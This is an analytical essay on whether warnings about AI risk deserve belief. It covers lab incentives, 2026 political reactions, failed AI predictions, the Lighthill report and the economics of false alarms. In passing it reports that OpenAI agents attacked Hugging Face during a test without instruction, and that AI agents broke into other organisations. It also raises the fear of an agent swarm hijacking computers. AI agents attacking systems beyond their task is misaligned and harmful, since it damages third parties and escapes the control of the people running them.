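The other result is that a laboratory that shows only its most alarming evidence can make its rival distrust all of it. Suppose a test gives an alarming result for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. If a laboratory announces a single test in advance and the result is alarming, a rival who saw a 10% chance that the model was dangerous should raise that estimate to 31%. But if the laboratory privately runs five independent tests and shows only the most alarming result, without falsifying anything, the rival will see an alarming result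 for 67% of safe models and almost all dangerous ones. The same result should then raise the rival's estimate only to 14%, as little as the warning from the company that gains from alarm.

In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. The model shows how distrust can arise between two sensible companies, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the distrust between real companies arises this way.

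*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a later stage, when companies have agreed to slow down. In this model, a firm's rivals can see its new capabilities only when it deploys them, some time after developing them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before anyone responds, and the more tempting it becomes to break the agreement. A company that sincerely wants to slow down therefore has to be able to check what its rivals are developing and let them, or someone they trust, check its own work.

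### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several people still at Anthropic agreed in public. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads work on aligning the company's models with human interests, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

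Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*, Trump first answered that there would always be something to stop the machines: "We'll have a little gear. Boom."

Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had told them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

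Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every leading AI company, then setting common standards and limits on the speed of development among companies in democracies, and finally reaching an agreement with authoritarian governments. He did not propose a halt. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei also said that people had accused the company of hype and regulatory capture before.

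Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* argues that withholding new capabilities while research continues makes cheating attractive.

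Trump then called the idea that AI threatens humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Prior (2026) collected reactions from Congress in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts*. Brad Knott of North Carolina distrusted people in big business who wanted "to leverage big government to suppress competition". Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist and software founder, saw "a false sense of urgency". He said any executive predicting doom could stop the work at their own company, so something else must be going on.

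Other Republicans disagreed. Jay Obernolte of California, who chairs the House task force on AI, spoke of "warning shots" and feared an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl. He believed Trump was attacking excessive regulation rather than all oversight. But one senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility, and that Coxon was wrong.

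The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also made the monopoly accusation, writing that Amodei's plan would use "regulatory monopolies" to hold back China (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

### How the accusations fit the facts

Marketing is a poor explanation for these warnings. A company might boast that its model is dangerously clever, but it would have less reason to publicise break-ins by its agents, since business customers want software that stays within its instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their agents had broken into other organisations. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic lacked a plan is also unlikely to attract customers.

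Investors may react differently from customers. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst cited in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Anthropic, OpenAI cảnh báo rủi ro AI và thúc đẩy kiểm soát*, thinks calls for caution can help AI companies win over investors before going public. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public. Investors might reasonably pay more for a company that seems both powerful and careful. But a company about to go public also has reason to avoid frightening investors or inviting new rules, and neither source shows which effect was larger.

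Knott's suspicion fits the facts better, because the companies did ask for rules. Alberto observes that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated frontier progress when the essay appeared. A general slowdown does little harm to whoever is ahead, since it gives followers less opportunity to catch up.

Downing's point is weaker than it looks. If two companies both fear an accident, each may want both to slow down but be afraid to do so alone. A sincere company in that position will ask for rules that bind everyone, but so will a company that wants to hold back its competitors, which makes the request weak evidence of either motive. Downing does show that the companies have a choice. If they believe the risk is as high as Hubinger says, they should explain why they are racing at all. Amodei's explanation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that a careful company at the front can lead the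 others to adopt better practices. The critic thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it also makes them race faster.

The details of a company's proposal are better evidence of its motives than the fact that it asks for regulation. In his November essay, Amodei opposed both a broad ban on state AI laws and weakening AI companies' liability for the harm they cause. A firm that wanted rules mainly for its own protection would probably have asked for at least one of these in return. However, a large company can more easily afford the legal department needed to comply with fifty sets of state rules than a start-up can.

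The distraction charge fits least well, because much of the alarm in September was about incidents that had already happened. MacCarthy took these incidents seriously and wanted compulsory safety testing and liability for harm, but he opposed vague agreements to slow development. He blamed careless product and test design, not growing capability. Someone can reject the monopoly theory, believe the incident reports and still think Amodei recommended the wrong remedy.

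The same distinction applies to Knott's suspicion, which is a good reason to read a bill closely and ask who would gain from it, but not to think the danger is small, because a company can profit from a rule against a real danger. Trump goes further with the word "hoax", claiming that the danger is not real, and the companies' motives can't establish that.

### Acts that cost something

Words are cheap, so people look for acts that an insincere company would avoid. Suppose an act costs a company *C* and brings it a reward *R*, such as publicity or friendlier rules. A company that only wants to look careful will act if *R* is greater than *C*. A company that believes in the danger also values the harm it expects to prevent, *V*, so it will act if *R* + *V* is greater than *C*. The act separates the two only when

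*R* < *C* < *R* + *V*.

Publishing an essay costs almost nothing, so both kinds of company will do it. Withholding a model reduces sales, but it can also bring publicity. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview drew worldwide attention, and large partners received the model anyway. The decision probably still cost Anthropic money, but outsiders cannot tell whether *C* was greater than *R*.

Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Zuckerberg cited the delay to argue that companies already have enough reason to be careful and that the industry does not need to slow down. The delay may have been sincere, but it also helped Meta, which opposed a general slowdown.

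Pausing training is harder to explain as publicity, because customers don't see the delay and rivals keep working. OpenAI temporarily slowed its scaling and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which models learn from rewards. That partly answers Downing, since a company did stop some of its own work. Sceptics can reply that the pause was short and came after OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company, when lawyers and business partners might have insisted on it anyway. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* adds that nobody seems willing to slow the race.

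Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Thezvi agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision. Outsiders can't measure the revenue a company gave up, so they have to treat Amodei's claim as another statement by an interested party.

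People who give up their own money provide clearer evidence that the warnings are not marketing. Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic, which Alexander thinks was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million. Neither man was acting for his company, and both damaged their companies' reputations. A marketing campaign would be unlikely to drive away researchers and have them accuse their employer of gambling with people's lives.

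Sceptics can fairly reply that fame is also a reward, and that Coxon became far better known within a week than most researchers do in a career. They can also point out that among thousands of employees, a few would probably resign in alarm even if the danger were slight. It therefore matters how many employees are worried. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter urging the US government to establish international safeguards that would let countries slow automated AI research together, though they gave up much less by signing than they would have by resigning.

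Even a great sacrifice shows only that someone believes what they say. Coxon may have been sincere and still wrong, as the anonymous Democrat thought. That lawmaker at least disputed the prediction rather than Coxon's motive.

### Scientists without a stake

Alexander's main argument against the marketing theory is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented work at large AI conferences. Over half gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio turned to similar work the same year. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, goes much further than any chief executive and wants an immediate, indefinite,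 international moratorium on frontier AI development.

The survey is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but weaker evidence that academics are equally worried, since Alexander reports no separate figure for company employees. Researchers who give a 10% estimate may also be more concerned about other problems. In 2023 Sara Hooker, who then led the research organisation Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat that existential risk had been a "fringe topic" at a large conference that May, and that the few researchers who discussed it felt marginalised. She and Alexander may both be right, because researchers can hold a worrying opinion without ever working on the problem.

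People who sign a public warning about AI may not agree with everything in it. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of a 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and received 37 contributions. Almost none of the contributors had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The contributors signed because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention, and their worries included misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power. The sample is small, and those who replied may differ from those who did not. Still, a legislator who takes every signature as a prediction of extinction will overestimate how many signatories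 expect it.

Alexander also shows that Amodei had these fears before he founded his company, so he is very unlikely to have invented them to protect it. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long discussion about superintelligence destroying humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast he hoped that organisations building AI could cooperate on safety.

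However, a long record of warning makes each new warning less informative, because someone who has worried about AI since 2013 would probably warn whether or not the danger had grown. Amodei's September essay is more informative because he changed his mind about timing. He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. Sceptics can answer that his interests had also changed, since by 2026 he had a leading position to defend and shares to sell.

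In *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, Kantrowitz (2023) accepts that the people predicting extinction may have reached their conclusions in good faith, but argues that others exploit them, which benefits large firms and hurts open-source developers. If so, companies that quote a sincere scientist may still be acting out of self-interest.

### Letting outsiders look

An outside test avoids the question of motive because its result is equally true whether or not the company wanted publicity. When the British institute tested Mythos, Anthropic's reasons for calling the model dangerous mattered little. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and both models of how rival companies behave support this view.

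Evaluators can help only if they have enough access and do not depend on the company. According to Báo Quảng Ninh, Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complained that AI companies wanted to write the audit criteria and choose the auditors themselves, rather than asking government agencies for more oversight. His complaint fits the voluntary arrangements of September better than Amodei's November essay, which proposed legally requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

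Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators some access, but thezvi reports that the companies have not provided the full employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. This is an ordinary commercial reason and doesn't necessarily mean they are hiding anything, but it leaves legislators relying partly on the companies' word, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report did.

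Thezvi also doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He says Anthropic already prepares one safety framework to satisfy California's law and follows a different one in practice.

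## Failed predictions and the cost of false alarms

A legislator may dismiss a warning about AI even when they believe it is sincere, because AI researchers have been sincerely wrong before. Sceptics can cite almost seventy years of missed dates, but these errors are not all of the same kind. If a prediction comes true late, the forecaster misjudged the speed of progress, whereas if it never comes true, they may have misjudged what was possible.

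### Predictions and outcomes since 1957

| Who and when | Words | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 | 30 years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs" | 1967 | Most still do not | False |
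| The New York Times on the perceptron, 1958 | "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence" | No date | The machine sorted simple images | False of that machine |
| Simon, early 1960s | "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | Early 1980s | Machines still cannot do all of it | False |
| Sergey Brin of Google on driverless cars, 2012 | "count on one hand the number of years until ordinary people can experience this" | 2017 | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020 | Three years late, in one area |
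| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | AI matched doctors on some image tasks, but hospitals hired more radiologists | Partly right |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year" | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in 2025, with an employee in each car | At least five years late |
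| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "in three to six months, where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Anthropic's model wrote over 80% of the company's new code in May 2026 | Late, and close at one company |

Simon and Newell, two of the founders of AI research, also predicted in their lecture that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes the lecture at length. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996, so the theorem prediction came true about as late as the one about a chess champion. The music prediction is harder to score because critics disagree.

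The two men had some evidence. Programs could already prove mathematical theorems, play draughts fairly well and compose in an old style of counterpoint, though Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples. Both men seem to have assumed that methods that worked on small problems would soon work on large ones.

Simon did not think he had failed. In an email exchange with Rapaport (1998), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That is defensible if the predictions are judged on the direction of research, but not if someone had to use them to plan for 1967. His claim about "any work", which a book extract from Macmillan places in the early 1960s, is harder to defend. Around the same time, John McCarthy founded a laboratory at Stanford with the goal of building a fully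 intelligent machine within a decade.

The hype about the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, came from the Navy and Rosenblatt rather than from reporters. The New York Times attributed its list of the machine's abilities to the Navy, which was paying for the work. The Navy's Digital Computer Newsletter (1958) claimed that Rosenblatt had already proven the concept of a machine that could recognise its surroundings without human training. The evidence was a simulation on an IBM 704 computer, and a pilot model was still about a year away. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, wrote that the world was "about to witness the birth of such a machine".

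The finished perceptron had 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. Modern neural networks do see, talk and write, so much of the Navy's 1958 predictions could be called correct but sixty years early. However, a planner who had budgeted for a talking machine in 1958 would have gone decades without getting one.

Hinton told an audience in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists immediately, though he added that it might take ten years for AI to surpass them. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Specialist training takes about five years in the United States, so if hospitals had followed his advice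 in 2016, they would have begun to run short of radiologists in 2021.

Amodei's prediction is harder to judge because he did not say whose code he meant. In April 2025 the heads of Google and Microsoft said AI wrote roughly 20% to 30% of their companies' code. In October Amodei claimed that AI already wrote 90% of the code on many teams at Anthropic. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A sceptic can fairly say that he missed his date even at his own company. Yet someone who had dismissed his prediction and expected the share to stay low would have been further from the truth.

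Most of these predictions were promises, so a sceptic who cites them against a warning about extinction is comparing different kinds of claim. The comparison is still relevant because warnings about future models depend on forecasts of their capabilities, and researchers who overestimate capabilities will also overestimate the dangers. But since 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated benchmark scores, so the old promises are a poor guide to the direction of recent errors.

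### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council faced much the same question as ministers do now: how far to believe AI researchers whose earlier predictions had failed. The council had been receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and its chairman commissioned a report from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

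Lighthill saw respectable progress in practical automation and in computer models of the brain. He was much more critical of the work on robots that was supposed to connect them. He wrote that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised". Public claims had gone further than most researchers' expectations, and when those claims failed, they embarrassed these researchers too.

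His main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities that a program has to consider. If a game offers 30 moves at each turn, there are 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, sequences of ten moves. A computer a million times faster could look only about four moves further ahead in the same time, because four more moves multiply the number of sequences by 30⁴, or 810,000. Faster machines alone would therefore not be enough to make programs that searched blindly succeed.

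Respected scientists had written to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence on a human scale was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He compared these new predictions with earlier ones that had failed and did not believe them, and he was right about both dates.

But Lighthill also made dismissive predictions that failed. He considered handwriting recognition "completely out of reach", yet banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s. He thought research on ordinary speech recognition had been a waste of money and doubted that machine translation would become versatile enough to sell, but phones now transcribe speech and translate text. He had noticed that programs succeeded only when they contained a great deal of knowledge about their subject, but he did not foresee that later systems would learn most of that knowledge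 from data.

Lighthill did better when he limited a dismissal to a particular period, because a minister then knows when to reconsider the question. When some researchers hoped to build teaching machines that could converse with pupils, he replied only that the 1970s were the wrong decade to start.

The introduction to a later reprint of the Lighthill report blames it for a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and their funders, which lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme came in 1982. The failed predictions may not have been the only cause. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the research council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, although his report appeared independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer quite strong. Agar also traces the report's criticisms to Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research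 stays close to practical problems.

AI researchers objected to Lighthill's methods at the time. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, McCarthy pointed out that Lighthill named many authors he had consulted but no specific papers. Lighthill remained satisfied, writing in 1982 that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI research at Edinburgh to flourish. The headline of a 1986 interview quoted him as saying that the field had developed very much as he forecast. Nobody knows what British researchers would have achieved with steadier funding on the slow computers of the 1970s, so the harm from his dismissal of the field is as hard to measure as the harm from a false alarm.

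### Always twenty years away

A list of famous failures is a biased sample, because people remember bold predictions that went wrong. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to reduce this bias by using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range.

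In Armstrong and Sotala's study, predicted dates for AI's arrival often differed by more than fifty years, but forecasters most often placed it 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions the study attributed to experts, 21 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that researchers expect AI to arrive just before they die, in time to save them. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

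The study's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, is based on a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) reports that the study's spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. The researchers had apparently used a column for how each person reached a prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". As a result, some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

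Armstrong then divided the same data by profession. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives the results.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| People working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups were small, but people trying to build human-level AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it within 10 to 25 years. A legislator who hears from an AGI company is therefore probably hearing from the optimistic end of the field, even if everyone at the company is sincere.

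Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with the rest and found a very similar spread in how many years away they placed AI. They inferred that recent predictions may suffer from the same biases. That worry is reasonable, but the similarity does not show that the recent predictions will fail. Someone who predicts AI in twenty years, every year, will be wrong each time until the year that is actually twenty years before AI arrives, when the same prediction will be correct.

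Experts tend to judge well when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. People who predict when human-level AI will arrive get no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala distrusted these predictions for that reason, and concluded that everyone should attach much more uncertainty to the dates, in both directions.

Simon was an optimist, so sceptics who quote only him overlook more cautious forecasts by other AI researchers. In 1973 Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, published a more representative survey, which asked a group of experts when computers would reach adult human intelligence. The most common answer was more than 50 years, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many experts therefore already agreed with Lighthill, whose report appeared the same year, that human-level AI was not close.

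### When a false alarm was worth raising

The earlier comparison of expected costs also gives a threshold, the lowest probability of harm that justifies action. For a harm of probability *p* and loss *L*, a measure that costs *C* and prevents a share *r* of the loss on average is worthwhile when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Acting on a warning is worthwhile on average if the probability of harm is above *C* / (*r* × *L*), where *C* is the cost of the measure, *L* is the loss if the harm occurs, and *r* is the share of that loss the measure prevents. If the measure costs 1 and prevents half of a loss of 100, the threshold is 2%. A warning that puts the probability at 5% is well above this threshold. Spending 1 would save 2.5 on average, even though 19 times in 20 no harm would occur if nobody acted.

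Suppose a government acts on twenty such warnings, each about an unrelated danger, and each measure halves the chance of harm. It spends 20 and saves 50 on average. Yet there is a 60% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case voters will have paid for what look like twenty false alarms.

To judge the forecasters, the legislator has to compare the outcomes with the probabilities the forecasters stated. The table shows how likely it is that none of twenty independent warnings would come true if the stated probability were correct and nobody acted on the warnings.

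| Stated probability of harm | Chance of twenty uneventful outcomes |
|---|---|
| 2% | 67% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 20% | 1% |
| 50% | About one in a million |

Twenty forecasts in a row without the event happening would deservedly ruin the reputation of someone who said 50% each time, but would count only slightly against someone who said 5%. A rival who said 0% each time would have predicted the same record with certainty, so the record favours the rival over the 5% forecaster by a factor of a little under three, which is a reason to lower one's estimate a little but not to stop listening to the forecaster.

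Listeners can rarely do this for AI, because many warnings come without a probability. Someone who heard "AI could cause a catastrophe" as "AI will" will conclude that the warning was badly wrong if no catastrophe happens.

The warner and the listener may also have different thresholds for acting. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, suppose that losing the flock would be 100 times as bad for the shepherd as calling for help, but only ten times as bad for his neighbours as running up the hill. If help always saves the flock, the shepherd should call whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 1%, and the neighbours should come only when it exceeds 10%. If the chance is 5%, he should call even though they should stay at home. A researcher who cares about the whole human future and a minister who has to pay for a measure this year can reasonably disagree in the same way.

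### The argument about crying wolf

Some people who worry about AI fear that early warnings will make later ones less credible. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) studied five well-known predictions in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, including those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. In 2023, when governments suddenly began paying attention to warnings about extinction, Ó hÉigeartaigh cautioned that this attention might have come too soon.

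He thought it most likely that AI capable of causing extinction was more than ten years away. In that case, by 2028 AI would have brought many benefits and some ordinary harms, and the alarm of 2023 would seem silly. Politicians who had risked their reputations on it would be embarrassed and harder to persuade a second time, even though the danger might then be just beginning. He still wanted researchers to speak up, but to say plainly that they did not know when such AI would come, that it might take decades, and that the time was needed to prepare.

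Others answered that even if progress was slow, AI would be doing such impressive things by the 2030s that nobody would laugh at the people who had worried. The counter-argument was that impressive and useful systems would make the public less afraid. Events by late 2026 did not clearly support either side. When Republicans dismissed the warnings that September, the most prominent complaints were about the companies' motives, with little mention of earlier alarms. But alarm had also risen because AI agents had broken into other organisations, so this was hardly the quiet period Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind.

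Katja Grace, who found the error in the 2012 study, thinks people fear false alarms too much. People now use "crying wolf" for any public alarm about something that turns out well, though the boy in the fable was lying. She argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one real attack. This assumes the response always works; if it prevents only half the loss, the figure is 49. People who see a small but serious risk may keep quiet because they believe they get only one chance to raise the alarm. Grace does not want to excuse alarmists for being wrong, and suggests keeping detailed records of predictions and scoring them.

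The difference between the two views comes down to how much credibility a false alarm destroys. Call the cost of that loss *K*. Since a false alarm happens with probability 1 − *p*, a warning is worth giving when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *K*.

With the earlier numbers, the threshold is 2% when *K* is 0 and almost 6% when *K* is 2, so at the higher *K* the warning at 5% is no longer worth giving. Ó hÉigeartaigh's caution makes sense if *K* is large. Grace answers that *K* depends on how listeners respond when nothing happens, and that they could learn to respond better.

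Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, published on Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the listener's mistake with a patient who wants to try an untested drug. The doctor advises against 100 milligrams, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250, and later against 500, but the patient takes each dose without harm. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Each warning meant only that nobody had shown the dose to be safe. Alexander thinks people make the patient's mistake when they point out that earlier AI models, trained with less computing power, were harmless.

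His argument applies only to some warnings. A drug must become toxic at some dose, and the danger grows with the dose. Someone who predicts before every election that the winners will abolish democracy can't assume that the chance grows each time. After several normal elections, listeners should return to whatever they believed before, and faster if the person had claimed to be nearly certain. If the claim was only that each election carries a 2% chance, and listeners initially thought this as likely as there being no danger at all, then after three uneventful elections they should still give the claim a probability of about 48.5%.

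AI is more like the drug than the election in one respect, because models become more capable each year. But we can be less sure that AI will cause a catastrophe at some level of capability than that a drug will become toxic at some dose. A sceptic can reasonably think there may be no such threshold for AI. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the threshold falls within the next ten generations of models, with each equally likely, and a 50% chance that none of the ten is dangerous.

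| Generations that proved safe | Chance that a danger lies ahead | Chance that the next generation is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 9% | 9.1% |

Each safe generation makes her more doubtful that there is any danger, as the sceptics say it should. It also makes the next generation riskier, as Alexander says, because the danger threshold, if there is one, must lie in the smaller range that remains. People on both sides can learn from the same safe releases, and a government that tests new models when the risk is at least 2% should keep testing throughout.

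Alexander's argument would also protect someone whose warning is wrong. A person who says that AI will "eventually" destroy humanity can repeat the claim forever without it being proven false. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction, has repeatedly declined to give dates. He may not know them, but his listeners have no track record to check. They should judge an undated warning by its argument, without giving it extra credit for the person's reputation as a forecaster or penalizing it as a failed prediction.

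Policymakers have to discount vague warnings more than dated ones that miss narrowly, or researchers will learn to be vague. Hinton said in 2023 that AI more intelligent than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years. Nobody can count that forecast as a failure before 2043, but people will eventually be able to say whether he was right. Researchers can make a warning easier to check by adding an earlier sign to look for, such as a model that passes a specified test by a specified year.

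### Evidence from tornado warnings

Meteorologists have issued enough warnings to measure the effect of false alarms. For about three in four American tornado warnings, no tornado occurs in the warned area. Forecasters accept this rate because sheltering for a while is a minor inconvenience compared with being caught outside in a tornado.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States between 1986 and 2004. After allowing for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they hit, it found more casualties in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The likely explanation is that people who have sheltered for nothing are slower to shelter again.

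Simmons and Sutter found that longer notice before a tornado reduced casualties by about as much as false alarms increased them. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives simply by warning more often and accepting more false alarms, or by warning less often to reduce them. *K* in the inequality above is large enough to matter.

The evidence on behaviour is less clear. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States. They thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions did not match their county's record. That record also did not predict whether they said they would take shelter. The earlier study deserves more weight on the harm false alarms do, because casualty figures reflect what people did rather than what they reported about themselves. But it did not observe anyone deciding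 to ignore a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways its statistics missed.

Neither result gives a value of *K* for AI. People in a tornado-prone county may hear several warnings a year and can see afterwards whether a tornado came. Legislators hear warnings about different AI dangers from different people, over many years, and may blame one group for another's mistake. A campaigner who exaggerates can therefore make legislators distrust a careful researcher. Still, the tornado studies make it hard to claim that false alarms do no harm.

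### When the warning works

Programmers spent much of the 1990s repairing software that stored years as two digits and might treat 2000 as 1900. Estimates of worldwide spending on the problem, known as Y2K, range from $300 billion to $600 billion. Some newspapers and preachers predicted that power grids would fail and aircraft would crash. Almost nothing went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people came to cite Y2K as an example of needless panic.

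The people who had done the repairs saw it differently. They had worked on the problem for years before most of the public heard of it, and the United Nations had supported a centre that tracked each country's progress. The fault was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that had not been properly repaired miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

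Sceptics reasonably reply that countries that spent much less on Y2K repairs, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. They argue that if the repairs had prevented a disaster elsewhere, these countries should have had one. Defenders answer that these countries relied less on old computer systems and could use fixes that others had already paid for. The comparison suggests that some of the money prevented real failures and some was wasted, but it doesn't show how much.

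Y2K was also an easier problem than AI. Everyone knew the date, and programmers knew how to fix it. By late 1999 many governments were confident that nothing terrible would happen, although the public was slower to hear this. Officials who restrict an AI model don't know when a harm would have occurred or whether the restriction would have prevented it. If the harm never occurs, both supporters and opponents of the restriction will claim they were right.

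The best evidence about Y2K was the faults that programmers found and recorded before the deadline, because each one showed what would have gone wrong without a repair. Officials who restrict an AI model could ask for a similar record, such as a list of the attacks that the restrictions blocked and an outside estimate of how many would have succeeded.

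## What experts disagree about, and how the disagreement is heard

An official who can't tell from past warnings whether to believe a new one may ask experts when the danger could arrive. Recent forecasts include 2028, 2042, 2050 and 2098. These dates are not all answers to the same question, but she could easily conclude from the spread that nobody knows anything.

### Dates and definitions

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth edition of a survey that began in 2016. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied.

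LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, answered in April and May 2026, and the AI Futures Project revised its dates that April. The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

| Who answered | When | What AI has to do | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
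| AI Impacts' researchers, on jobs | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
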